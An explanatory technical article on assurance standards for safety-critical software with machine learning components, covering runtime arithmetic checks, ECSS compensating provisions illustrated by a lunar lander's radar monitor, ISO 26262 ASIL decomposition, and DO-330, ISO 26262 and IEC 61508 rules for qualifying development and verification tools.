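Developers can also have the main processor check the accelerator's results as it runs. Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplying a list of inputs *x* by a table of weights *W* to get a list of outputs *y*. The developers add up each column of *W* in advance to get a list *c*. If the accelerator has calculated correctly, the sum of the entries in *y* must equal *c* · *x*, apart from small rounding differences. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the accelerator does a million multiplications, and the check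 needs only a thousand.

This check catches most arithmetic errors, but two errors can cancel out, and correct arithmetic on an old frame will pass. Time stamps and a deadline can catch old frames. Together, these measures could justify much less scrutiny of the firmware's calculations, provided that the checking code meets level C and the accelerator can't overwrite it.

If developers move an approved model to a new computer, for example to change the accelerator, EASA lets them keep most of the evidence about data and training, but the objectives for converting the model, implementing it and testing it on the new computer apply again.

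### Lowering the model's level by design

The arithmetic check lowers the demand on one item by raising it on another. A formal ECSS rule does the same for a whole function through compensating provisions, such as a hardware backup.

ECSS sorts functions into categories I to IV by the severity of their failure, then assigns the software a category from A to D. A compensating provision lowers the software's category by one step. If the provision is itself software, it must meet the category the original software would have had without the provision.

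| Function category and severity | Software without a provision | Software with a provision | Software used as the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, catastrophic | A | B | A |
| II, critical | B | C | B |
| III, major | C | D | C |
| IV, minor or negligible | D | Not defined | Not defined |

For the lunar lander, the relevant failure is a crash caused by a distance estimate from the model that makes the boosters fire too late. ECSS expects this failure to be rated critical, a severity level that includes loss of mission, so the function is category II. Without a compensating provision, the model's software is category B.

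That classification is somewhat debatable. The safety column of the same ECSS severity table lists "loss of system" as catastrophic, and a crashed lander is arguably a lost system. On that reading, the function would be category I and its software category A, which the handbook doesn't cover.

Suppose the project accepts category II and adds a monitor with its own radar altimeter. A lander that descends at speed *v* and can brake at a net deceleration *a* needs a height of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 60 metres a second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, that is 600 metres. With a 100-metre margin, the monitor fires the boosters at 700 metres, even if the model estimates a much greater height.

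If this monitor meets the ECSS requirements for a compensating provision, the model's software drops from category B to category C, and the monitor's software has to be category B. This is worthwhile because the monitor is a short conventional program that engineers can read, trace to its requirements and test at its limits. It can also be less precise than the model, because firing early only wastes fuel.

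The margin still needs to be large enough for the boosters to reach full thrust in time, but not so large that the monitor fires on ordinary descents and the model serves no purpose. ECSS likewise says that how quickly the system must respond to a failure should drive the design.

A procedure can also count as a compensating provision, but an operator on Earth would be of little help here. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and the lander falls another 156 metres in that time, even before adding the operator's reaction time. A second provision would not lower the model's software to category D, because the ECSS rule requires at least one provision and lowers the category by one step however many there are.

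When the model drops to category C, so does the software around it, including the inference library and the accelerator firmware. This helps considerably if the firmware has few development records, though category C still has its own requirements. But if the monitor runs on the same computer, the operating system has to be category B because a fault in it could stop the monitor. For category B applications, ECSS advises that the model and its monitor share as little hardware as possible, including power supplies, memory and data connections.

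In another ECSS example, a spacecraft approaches a target in orbit, and a model uses camera images to estimate the distance between them. A collision would be catastrophic, so without a compensating provision the model's software would be category A, and the handbook would not apply to it. The project therefore adds a Kalman filter as the provision. This standard algorithm estimates a moving object's position from a prediction and a series of measurements. The filter calculates the range in which the distance should lie, and if the model's estimate falls outside it, the spacecraft can fall back on its other sensors or move away. By the same ECSS rule, the filter's software has to be category A and the model's drops to B, which brings the model within the handbook's scope.

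### When the monitor fails with the model

This depends on the monitor working when the model fails. Suppose the model misjudges the distance dangerously in one landing out of a thousand, and the monitor does so equally often. If their failures are independent, both will fail together in one landing out of a million. But if a tenth of the model's failures happen in conditions that also make the monitor fail, both will fail together in about one landing out of ten thousand, a hundred times as often.

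Dust from the lander's engines could cause the same error in two identical laser altimeters, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A second altimeter therefore protects against a broken sensor but not against dust. The example monitor has its own radar, but it also needs the lander's speed. If it gets the speed from the same navigation system as the model, one error could affect both. The Kalman filter has a similar weakness if its measurements include the model's estimates, because a slow drift in those estimates could shift the permitted range with it.

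The main ECSS advice on this is "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". Two networks trained on similar images are likely to have the same gaps. If neither was trained on images of a landing site in deep shadow, both may misjudge one. A second network is also as difficult to qualify as the first, and the rule places the higher demand on the provision, so a network is a poor choice for that role. For the lander, a category B network would monitor a category C network, and the project would be better off without the monitoring network.

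The slogan is a good default, but it isn't a complete test of independence. ECSS mentions a second machine learning algorithm as an option for the lander, though it prefers a classical one. Two networks that use different sensors and separately collected data may have less in common than a network and a formula that both depend on one altimeter. Problems in the model's data can also affect a conventional monitor. ECSS suggests checking whether each new input resembles the model's training data. If the training images had wrong labels, this check would accept similar images and the model would get them wrong.

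Switching to the backup can also introduce a hazard. ECSS warns that a system may pass through other unsafe states on its way to the safe one. For example, if the lander's model and monitor disagree repeatedly near the 700-metre line, a badly designed switch could turn the boosters on and off.

### Splitting a level in cars

ISO 26262 has a similar method called ASIL decomposition. Designers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and assign them to sufficiently independent elements, each of which must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone. They can split an ASIL D requirement into D plus ordinary quality management, C plus A, or B plus B. They must still integrate and test the combined system at ASIL D.

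The split into D and ordinary quality management resembles the ECSS rule in that one element keeps the full level. The other element needs no safety level at all under this split, whereas ECSS lowers its category by only one step. The B and B split has no counterpart in ECSS, where a software provision always keeps the full category. EASA's position is stricter than either, because it allows no reduction inside the constituent.

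For a car that must stop for pedestrians, the most attractive split would assign ordinary quality management to the network and ASIL D to a simple conventional monitor, but that monitor is hard to build. The lander's monitor works because it can determine from height and speed alone when braking can't wait. No comparably short formula can distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow or a poster. A radar can detect that something is ahead, but if it triggers braking for every metal sign and drain cover, it creates a new hazard for the cars behind. If the designers can't find an independent element that meets the requirement without the network, they can't split the level, and the network, its inference library, driver and firmware all stay at ASIL D.

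## How DO-330 decides which tools to qualify and how thoroughly

The inference library and its driver have an item level because they fly on the aircraft, but the compiler and test harness stay on the ground and have no item level. A separate scheme in two documents covers these ground tools. DO-178C gives the criteria for whether a tool needs qualification and which of five tool qualification levels (TQLs) applies, with TQL-1 the most demanding. DO-330 sets out the work for each level. RTCA, a US standards body for aviation, published both documents in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published equivalent texts a month later.

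Neither document is law. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), manufacturers may use them to show compliance or propose another method, but those who use them must follow them in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is the European equivalent, and the two regulators have harmonised their guidance as far as practicable. Other industries can also adopt DO-330, but they first have to define their own criteria for choosing a tool's level, as the consultant Pothon explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013).

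### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. A qualified tool must give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. For example, a program that checks code against a coding standard must be as dependable as engineers reading the code, who also miss errors. According to Pothon, the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage such tools because they can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis.

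The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from a joint user group of the two standards bodies, describes when a tool needs no qualification. Developers don't have to qualify a tool if they don't use it to show that they have met an objective. If the tool could insert an error into the software, they can avoid qualification by verifying its output independently. If it could only miss an error, they can avoid qualification by verifying its output and also confirming the activity it performed.

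Confirming a tool's result can take as much work as doing the task by hand. For example, a coding-standard checker that finds nothing wrong in 20,000 lines of code may produce a one-line report. Somebody would have to read all 20,000 lines to confirm that result, which leaves little reason to run the checker.

Projects under DO-178C usually don't qualify their compilers, because developers test the compiled program anyway and the Forum for Aeronautical Software counts this testing as verification of the compiler's output. The strict form of the same-level rule, by contrast, would require a level C compiler for the runway detector.

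### The three criteria

When a tool does need qualification, its level depends on the level of the software and on which of three criteria the tool meets:

1. The tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool automates verification and could miss an error, and developers also use its result to justify dropping or reducing other work. That work can be another verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
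3. The tool could miss an error, but developers use its result only for the check that it performs.

Criterion 1 covers development tools. According to Pothon, the main and perhaps only examples are automatic code generators, which turn a diagram or other model into source code, and similar tools that generate configuration files or parameter data.

The older standard, DO-178B, put all verification tools in one group. DO-178C divides them between criteria 2 and 3 according to what developers use the results to justify, so the same tool can meet either. For example, an analyser might prove that no calculation in a program can overflow, meaning produce a number too large for the computer to store. If developers use the proof only to show that the code has no overflows, the analyser meets criterion 3. If they also use it to justify skipping the tests that feed extreme values into the program,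 it meets criterion 2.

The skipped tests might have caught errors other than overflows. DO-178C relies on several successive checks, which Pothon describes as filters, because each can catch what another misses. Removing one means relying more on the rest. Not everyone found this distinction obvious. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a talk by an engineer at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, added "WTF?" to a slide that showed the levels and a quotation explaining the problem.

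### The table of levels

| Criterion that the tool meets | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: could miss an error, and replaces other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Cofer lists the same levels, as does *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a guide from the tool vendor LDRA. The levels also match the table that the FAA gives manufacturers for reclassifying older tools.

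For development tools, the table nearly matches the strict form of the same-level rule, because the tool's level drops one step whenever the software's level does. The main difference is that developers can avoid qualification by verifying the tool's output.

For verification tools, the table contradicts the strict form. A coding-standard checker gets TQL-5 whether the software is level A or level D. If developers of level A software also use a verification tool's result to justify skipping other work, the tool rises only to TQL-4, the same as a code generator for level D software.

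The usual defence of this leniency is that a verification tool can only miss an error already in the product, and a review or another test may still catch it.

This argument is convincing for ordinary code, which engineers review and test in several ways, but less so for the detector's network. Engineers can't find mistakes by reading its weights, so the test on held-back frames is almost the only check on what it has learned. If the test harness reports 99% accuracy when the true figure is 90%, few later steps are likely to reveal the error. At level C, the table would still assign the harness TQL-5, even if developers used its score to justify skipping other checks.

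### What the levels require

TQL-5 has 14 objectives and TQL-1 has 76, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, which adds that most tools are TQL-5.

At TQL-5, a tool's users can treat it as a black box and need no records of how its makers built it. Most of the objectives concern the tool's use. Users establish why the tool needs qualification, define what it must do, install it and test it in the environment where it will run. Cofer describes the expected evidence as test cases showing that the tool meets the user's requirements.

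The user also has to keep the tool under version control, apply quality assurance and analyse its known problems. Pothon concedes that this analysis may be difficult when the vendor shares no data, but the committee wanted users to look for limitations that would weaken their claims.

DO-330 is slightly inconsistent about whether TQL-5 needs a separate tool qualification plan. One part requires the plan only for TQL-1 to TQL-4, while a table of objectives lists it for all five levels. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) resolves this by letting developers put the information in the software's certification plan instead. They should at least describe the tool and its interfaces, list the qualification data they will produce and state who is responsible for what. They should also cover special considerations, such as how they ensure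 that the tool is deterministic.

TQL-5 can apply to emulators, which imitate the aircraft's processor on an ordinary computer. The detector's developers might want to run tests on an emulator before the real processor is available. According to Pothon, they need to qualify the emulator only if they use those tests to show that the software is compatible with the target computer. In that case, they can run a representative set of tests on both the emulator and the target computer and compare the results. If the results match, they may run tests of that kind on the emulator alone.

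From TQL-4 up to TQL-1, the strictest level, qualification also covers how the tool was developed. Its developers must write requirements that describe everything it does, document its architecture and verify that it meets those requirements. Cofer summarises the objectives for these levels as essentially the same as those for the safety-critical software itself.

TQL-3 therefore resembles level C software development. The makers of a code generator would plan the work, write and review requirements and a design, trace the code to them, and measure how much of the code their tests run. They would also have to specify how the generator responds to failures. For example, if a diagram contains a loop that the generator can't translate, it should stop with an error message. Omitting the loop without warning and producing a plausible file would be much more dangerous than crashing.

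TQL-1 has slightly more objectives than level A flight software, which has 71. DO-330 adds a table of objectives for the tool's use, which flight software doesn't need. It also has rules for external components, which are outside routines the tool depends on, such as those that open files or allocate memory. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, reviewers check that the makers have identified these components and their interfaces correctly. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise every function the tool uses from these components. Few makers of ordinary office or research software could produce this evidence after the software was written.

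### Two tools for a level C detector

The detector's output check is ordinary code. Suppose its developers draw the logic as a diagram, and a **code generator** turns it into source code. The generator automates coding, which DO-178C covers, and its output becomes part of the aircraft's software. If engineers review all the generated code against the diagram, they don't need to qualify the generator. If they want to skip that review, the generator meets criterion 1 and needs TQL-3.

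A qualified generator can satisfy most of the objectives for reviewing source code, but Pothon lists two exceptions. Engineers must still analyse the generated code's worst-case running time and memory use, and check that the generator processed every input file. Qualification also provides no evidence that the diagram is right. If somebody drew the output check's horizon limit in the wrong place, even a perfect generator will reproduce that mistake in the code.

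Replacing tests is harder still. DO-330 describes three ways to do this. Engineers can test the generated code against the diagram, test it against the requirements from which they drew the diagram, or rely on the generator's qualification together with tests on a representative set of diagrams. This last set of tests can serve several versions of the software, but developers must show that it is equivalent to the tests it replaces. Cofer concludes that a qualified compiler or code generator offers little benefit.

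A **coding-standard checker** reads the source code and reports violations, such as a variable that is read before it has a value. It can't alter the code, and the software's developers use it only to meet the objective that source code conforms to the standard. It therefore meets criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. If the same program moved to the level A autopilot, the generator would need TQL-1, but the checker would still need only TQL-5.

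TQL-5 is less demanding than TQL-3, which gives developers a reason to leave the generator unqualified. They could instead qualify, at TQL-5, a separate program that compares the generated code with the diagram. Cofer suggests this approach for replacing a TQL-1 generator. It makes sense if comparing the code with the diagram is simpler than translating the diagram into code.

The comparison program has to cover every objective that applies to the generated code, and it must not share the generator's faults. If both programs use the same library to read diagrams, and that library reads "less than" as "less than or equal to", the comparison program will accept the wrong code. Pothon mentions separate teams, separate development processes and different technical approaches as ways to avoid such shared errors. Developers also have to prevent the unqualified generator from interfering with the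 comparison program while it runs.

Another option is to use two unqualified tools that do the same job differently and compare their outputs. DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an alternative method but doesn't define how much qualification they can replace, and Pothon warns that certification authorities may give different answers. Cofer answers "Probably" to the question of whether either tool would still need qualification.

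### Requirements for a tool

A tool can only be shown to work for a particular purpose, which the user states in the tool operational requirements. For the coding-standard checker, these would list the rules it must enforce, the programming language and version, the settings and the form of the report. LDRA points out that the requirements must be consistent, verifiable and detailed enough to show that the tool's output corresponds to the activity it replaces.

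These requirements need only cover the functions that the user relies on. From TQL-4 upwards, the tool's makers also write tool requirements, which must cover every function and feature. If the checker can also reformat code, the user might leave that feature out, but the makers would have to describe it and analyse whether it could affect the report.

The user then has to verify the checker against its operational requirements, for example by running it on files with known violations, and also validate the requirements themselves. If the project's coding standard has 120 rules but the operational requirements list only 100, the checker could pass every test and leave 20 rules unchecked. The developers would have to assign those 20 rules to human reviewers or another tool.

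Under DO-178C, the engineers responsible for the whole system validate the flight software's requirements. DO-330 makes validating a tool's requirements part of qualifying the tool, so the user has to assess whether the checker meets the project's needs.

### The user, the maker and the vendor

DO-330 divides the work between the tool's user and its developer, who may belong to different companies. The user decides whether the tool needs qualification, proposes its qualification level in the certification plan, deals with the certification authority, and installs and validates the tool. The developer designs, builds and tests it.

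*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the final responsibility lies with the user. A tool is also qualified only for a particular application. A code generator that one manufacturer has qualified for a flight display isn't automatically qualified for the runway detector, though the second project can reuse much of the evidence. LDRA adds that general approvals from testing organisations such as TÜV have no bearing on projects under DO-330.

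This scheme is harder to apply to commercial tools, because vendors usually design them before they know who the users will be. DO-330 therefore lets the vendor write its own version of the operational requirements and develop the tool from it. The user then adds the project's needs and limitations. For the code generator, the vendor might specify how the tool translates each diagram symbol, and the detector's developers might add that their diagrams must not use loops.

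Vendors often sell kits with ready-made requirements, tests and expected results. SciTools, which sells the code-analysis program Understand, charges $9,995 for TQL-5 templates, and customers who choose this package do the qualification themselves. This is one vendor's price, but it suggests that a small company can afford TQL-5 qualification.

Qualification is harder if a tool needs TQL-4 and its vendor has incomplete records. The user can try to supply the missing evidence, or qualify the tool at TQL-5 and give up the claim that raised its level. In the overflow example, developers of level A software would keep the analyser but also run the tests with extreme values. Users of a code generator can't lower its level this way, because the level depends on the tool's ability to insert errors. They have to find the missing evidence or verify the generated code.

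### Changes to a qualified tool

Developers can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if its version, operational requirements and environment are the same and the new use does not need a higher qualification level.

A user who replaces the computer on which the tool runs can assess the change without the developer's help. The user has to determine whether the developer's original test environment still represents the new one, and which of the user's own checks to repeat. If the tool itself changes, an impact analysis has to identify what to test again. A small change to how a code generator handles arithmetic, for example, could affect every file it produces. Projects therefore have a good reason to keep one version for years, even when the vendor has fixed bugs in later ones, provided they know about those bugs and can avoid them.

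The FAA lets manufacturers continue with the original qualification process for a verification tool qualified under DO-178B if the tool now needs TQL-5. If it needs TQL-4, they have to requalify it under DO-330. A development tool qualified under DO-178B can stay under its previous process if its original software level is high enough for the new requirement.

Experience with a tool can also count as evidence. In Pothon's example, developers first qualify a tool at TQL-5 and continue their other verification activities. If their records show that some of these activities never find errors, they may propose to drop those activities and raise the tool to TQL-4, using its service history to supplement the original evidence. The move to TQL-4 is necessary only for level A and B software, since criterion 2 requires no more than TQL-5 at level C.

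Finding no errors is weaker evidence than it may appear. Suppose reviewers examine 300 programs that the tool has passed and find no errors. If the programs are independent and the reviewers would notice any error, the developers can be 95% confident that the tool lets an error through in no more than about 1% of programs (3 ÷ 300). That may be good enough for the claim, but the result is very weak evidence if the reviewers were careless.

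DO-330 also discusses whether a tool can have a lower level than the table gives. This depends on how important the developers' claim for the tool is and how likely another activity is to catch the same errors. This is the closest the scheme comes to the graded form of the same-level rule. An applicant who wants the lower level has to coordinate closely with the certification authority. A similar note in DO-178B was hard to apply, and Pothon was unsure whether the new text would work better.

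### Tools used to build a tool

Applied strictly, the same-level rule extends from each tool to the tools behind it, without end. NASA stops at the tool a project uses, while DO-330 goes further back. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains how DO-330 does this for tools at TQL-1 to TQL-4.

When one tool is used to develop another, the first needs the same TQL as the second if it could insert an error into the second and nobody verifies its output. If the first tool could only miss an error, it needs TQL-5. Pothon notes that criterion 2 doesn't apply in this case.

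If the makers of the TQL-3 code generator use a script to write part of its source code and don't review the result, the script also needs TQL-3. If they do review it, neither the script nor the tools used to build it need qualification. The program that measures how much of the generator's code their tests run needs only TQL-5, and the tools used to build that program need no qualification.

This is a workable way to handle an endless chain of tools, because the full criticality level passes back only through tools that can insert errors and whose output nobody checks. One careful check late in the chain can therefore save a great deal of work on earlier tools.

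### A trial qualification of a model checker

Published accounts of real qualifications are rare, partly because companies treat the evidence as proprietary. NASA, with encouragement from the FAA, paid for two trial qualifications between 2014 and 2016 and released the material. Both covered formal methods tools, which use mathematical reasoning to analyse software.

NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the first, in which Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of Kind 2, an open-source model checker. A model checker tries to prove that a model of a system meets a requirement in every state the system can reach. Cofer, who worked on the study, gives the example of the logic that selects an autopilot's modes. One requirement is that exactly one mode is active at any time. A successful proof covers every sequence of button presses,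 whereas a test can try only some of them.

Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) produced a set of qualification documents for Kind 2. Their final report, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, also identifies obstacles to qualifying formal methods tools and proposes ways around them. *Issues, challenges and opportunities in the qualification of formal method tools* (Tinelli, 2015) names two difficulties: the tools are complex, and so prone to errors themselves, and they often rely on other formal tools from outside suppliers.

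The team also investigated a way to avoid qualifying the model checker, Kind 2. It can produce a proof certificate, a detailed record of the reasoning behind its answer that a separate program can check step by step. Developers could then qualify this proof checker instead. A small program that verifies an answer can be much easier to trust than the large one that found it. The approach resembles the arithmetic check on the detector's accelerator.

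This adds work, because the model checker has to produce a new certificate for every claim and the proof checker has to process it. Developers also need to separately check any program that translates the autopilot's logic into the model checker's input. If the translation is wrong, the proof may be flawless but apply to a different autopilot.

The second study, led by Kestrel Technology, covered two more tools. According to NASA, these were the model checker Java PathFinder and CodeHawk, an engine for programs that analyse code without running it. The final report, *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, by Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, also covers how to reduce the risk when developers connect several formal tools in a chain.

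Both qualifications were simulations, so no aircraft project could use them as approval for the tools. They still showed that researchers and regulators mean different things by a trustworthy tool. Formal methods researchers want to know that a tool is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. DO-333, DO-178C's formal methods supplement, requires developers to show that the underlying method is sound, typically by citing peer-reviewed papers. It leaves the soundness of the program itself to tool qualification, which at TQL-5 relies on black-box tests.

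A program could therefore use a sound method, pass its tests and still contain a coding mistake that sometimes produces a false proof. But Cofer was reluctant to raise the requirements, because developers might then avoid formal methods altogether. Participants at a 2015 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, shared this concern about unnecessary barriers. The proof checker can provide stronger evidence without making TQL-5 stricter for every other tool.

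## How standards outside aviation treat development tools

In aviation, the runway detector's test harness needs only TQL-5 because it can miss an error but can't insert one. A carmaker that used the same harness to test a pedestrian detector might have to put it in the most demanding tool class. ISO 26262 treats missing an error as seriously as inserting one, and a tool's class depends mainly on how likely developers are to notice the tool's mistakes.

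### Tool confidence in cars

Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, and ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2016), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, explain the procedure. It has five steps:

1. **Describe the use.** Developers record the tool's version, settings, purpose and environment, and the highest ASIL of anything they will use it for.
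2. **Rate the tool impact (TI).** The rating is TI1 if they can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the product nor hide one. In all other cases it is TI2.
3. **Rate the tool error detection (TD).** This is their confidence that they would prevent or notice a malfunction: high (TD1), medium (TD2), or low or unknown (TD3).
4. **Read off the tool confidence level (TCL).** A TI1 tool is always TCL1. A TI2 tool is TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3, matching its detection rating.
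5. **Qualify the tool if necessary.** TCL1 tools need no qualification. TCL2 and TCL3 tools do, by one or more of four methods.

ZVEI classifies a code generator as TCL3 if nobody checks its code, and as TCL1 if engineers fully verify the code through tests, reviews and static analysis. The generator is also TCL1 if developers compare its results with those of a second generator that does the same job, because the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. DO-330 does not settle how to treat a tool checked by a second generator.

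The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is confusing because it refers to the confidence a tool needs, and TCL1 is the lowest level. Vendors sometimes advertise their tool's ability to reach TCL1 as an achievement. Validas, a company that qualifies tools, points out that TCL1 usually means developers must check everything the tool produces, which can cost more than qualifying the tool.

The ASIL first makes a difference when developers choose a qualification method. TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a 2013 presentation by a testing company, reproduces the standard's recommendations:

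| Method | Highly recommended for TCL2 tools | Highly recommended for TCL3 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ASIL A, B, C | ASIL A, B |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ASIL A, B, C | ASIL A, B |
| Validation of the tool | ASIL D | ASIL C, D |
| Development to a safety standard | ASIL D | ASIL C, D |

The methods are still recommended at the other ASILs, but less strongly. A TCL3 tool therefore needs qualification even for an ASIL A function. Tools rated TCL1 are exempt, even when used for ASIL D brakes. A higher ASIL can make qualification less likely to be needed, because the extra product testing and review it requires may catch the tool's errors.

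Each method has practical problems. Confidence from use requires that the tool was used before for the same purpose, in a comparable environment and with an unchanged specification, and that its known errors were recorded systematically. However, TÜV SÜD notes that tools often change. Evaluating the development process means auditing the vendor, and auditing it again for new versions. Validation requires tests that match how the project uses the tool. No safety standard fully applies to tools, so a vendor who follows one when developing a tool has to select the relevant parts.

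Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, chose validation for a model checker used on a BMW self-driving system. The logic they were checking is ASIL D and must switch the car to a backup within 200 milliseconds when something fails. A false alarm from the model checker would only waste time, but a missed violation could leave a dangerous fault in the car. They therefore deliberately put faults into the model and confirmed that the checker reported them. This is close to the black-box testing that DO-330 requires at TQL-5, so the work can be similar even though TCL3 is the most demanding class and TQL-5 the least demanding level.

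Validas suggests similar tests for a harness that calculates a network's accuracy. The testers give it sets of results with known numbers of right and wrong answers, including sets with no results. If the harness reports 100% for an empty folder, a network could pass without anyone having tested it.

### How sure can developers be of catching an error?

The procedure depends on the detection rating, which is a judgement and can easily be too optimistic. For example, developers might rate a compiler TD1 because they test the compiled program anyway. Bagnara tests a short C function that contains a loop, and a single test runs every line of the source code. But when the compiler optimises for speed, it generates separate instructions for long and short loops, and the same test doesn't run all of them. According to Bagnara, tests that fully cover the source code may cover only 50% to 80% of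 the compiled code. Those tests could miss a compiler error in the rest.

Opinions differ on how to rate machine learning tools. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) says several could be TCL2 or TCL3, because their errors are hard to detect by other means. Validas considers TCL1 suitable for many training tools, since later tests will reveal a badly trained network, but recommends TCL3 for data and verification tools.

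Validas's approach works for the runway detector only if the tests are independent of the mistakes they are supposed to catch. If the training framework corrupts the weights badly enough to affect accuracy, the detector will score poorly on the held-back frames, so TD1 may be reasonable for that fault. That test doesn't reveal the labelling tool's ten-pixel shift, so the tool gets TD3 and TCL3 unless the developers check the labels another way. Giving the framework TCL1 therefore makes the labelling tool and the harness more important.

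### Tool classes in industry and on the railways

IEC 61508 classifies tools by what they produce. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation for a safety engineers' association, summarises the classes in the current edition:

- **T1** tools produce nothing that contributes to the running software, directly or indirectly. Examples are text editors and requirements tools that can't generate code.
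- **T2** tools support testing or verification. They can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one in the software. Test harness generators and static analysers are in this class.
- **T3** tools produce output that contributes to the running software, as a compiler does.

Developers must justify their choice of tools in all three classes. For a T3 tool, they also need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. Without that evidence, they need effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults could cause in the finished system.

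EL-Sayed criticises this scheme because the requirements for T2 and T3 tools don't become stricter as the SIL rises. A compiler is T3 at every SIL, although a separate table of recommended techniques does vary with the SIL. For instance, a restricted subset of the programming language is highly recommended only at SIL 3 and 4. EL-Sayed also considers it a weakness that T1 tools need neither qualification nor a risk analysis. If a requirements tool silently drops the requirement to close a valve, the programmers may never write that function.

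A third edition would bring IEC 61508 much closer to the graded form of the same-level rule. The version EL-Sayed presented in November 2024 combines three factors: what the tool can do wrong, how its users would detect an error, and the safety impact on a scale from 1 to 4 that corresponds to the SIL. Together, these determine the minimum level of confidence in the tool's use, called TUS:

| Safety impact | Could insert errors, output checked directly | Could insert errors, only later results checked | Could insert errors, no such check | Could only miss errors, no such check |
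|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | TUS-1 | TUS-1 | TUS-1 |
| 2 | None | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-1 |
| 3 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 | TUS-2 |
| 4 | TUS-1 | TUS-3 | TUS-4 | TUS-3 |

For unchecked tools that could insert errors, the required level equals the safety impact, as the strict form of the rule requires. A direct check lowers it by up to three steps. For tools that could only miss errors, the level drops by at most one step, a smaller reduction than under DO-330. A plan for using the tool and user documentation are highly recommended at every level. Evidence about the tool's specification is highly recommended from TUS-3 upward, and evidence about its internal design and tests only at TUS-4.

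IEC's 2025 draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, puts the new tool requirements in a binding annex. The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's project record (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The details may differ from those in EL-Sayed's table.

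European railways use the same three classes in EN 50716, which replaced separate standards for signalling and onboard software in 2023. Bagnara quotes a principle from one of those older standards, EN 50128, that when a tool replaces manual work, developers can show its output is sound through the same steps they would have used for that work. For example, if a program generates the track data for a signalling system, engineers can check the data as if a colleague had typed it.

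The April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, *Railway Applications*, addresses AI but adds no new technical requirements. CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, wants to correct misunderstandings about the existing text. The standard lists machine learning in its table of techniques for designing safety software, and the amendment would clarify that this table doesn't directly apply to support tools or to the production of data and source code. It would also add a note that tools in all three classes can contain AI. For cloud-based tools that change over time, developers should consider keeping local copies and recording the versions of any models, datasets and outside services involved.

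The draft comes close to the strict rule when it discusses trained models that carry out safety functions. It describes building a model and writing the algorithm that trains it as ordinary software engineering. If the function has a SIL, the software for both "would need to be developed in accordance with the relevant requirements" of the standard. This could mean that a training framework must meet the same requirements as onboard software, or that it must meet those for T3 tools because it is used only during development. The second reading fits the rest of the standard better, but the wording is open to dispute. The passage is in an annex that offers only guidance.

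CENELEC accepted comments on the draft until 26 June 2026 and plans to publish the amendment in April 2027, so it is not yet part of the standard.

### Space and medical devices

ECSS-Q-ST-80C, the software quality standard for European space projects, applies the strict form of the same-level rule to code generators, but only when developers use the generator to skip verification or testing of the generated code. They must then verify and validate the generator at least as thoroughly as the code itself would require. For other tools, developers mainly have to justify their choice and show that the tools suit the project.

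Medical device makers validate software for its intended use. ISO 13485, the industry's quality management standard, requires them to validate the software used in their quality system before first using it and, where appropriate, after changes. The effort must be proportionate to the risk of using the software. The standard has no equivalent of tool classes T1 to T3, so a manufacturer has to explain what could go wrong if, for example, a labelling tool mislabels scans, and choose tests accordingly. This is flexible, but two manufacturers could reach quite different conclusions about the same tool.

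### One converter under three standards

Suppose three companies use the same converter to turn networks with 32-bit weights into an 8-bit format. One is building the level C runway detector, another an ASIL D pedestrian detector for a car, and the third a SIL 3 system that stops an industrial press when someone reaches into it. At first, nobody checks the converted networks. Later, each company writes a separate program that works out what every converted weight and operation should be and compares the results with the converter's output.

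| Standard | Output unchecked | Every output compared with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | TQL-3 | No qualification |
| ISO 26262 | TCL3, preferably with validation or development to a safety standard | TCL1, no qualification |
| IEC 61508, current edition | T3, with evidence that it conforms to its specification | Still T3, but the comparison can make up for missing evidence |
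| IEC 61508, draft third edition | TUS-3 | TUS-1 |

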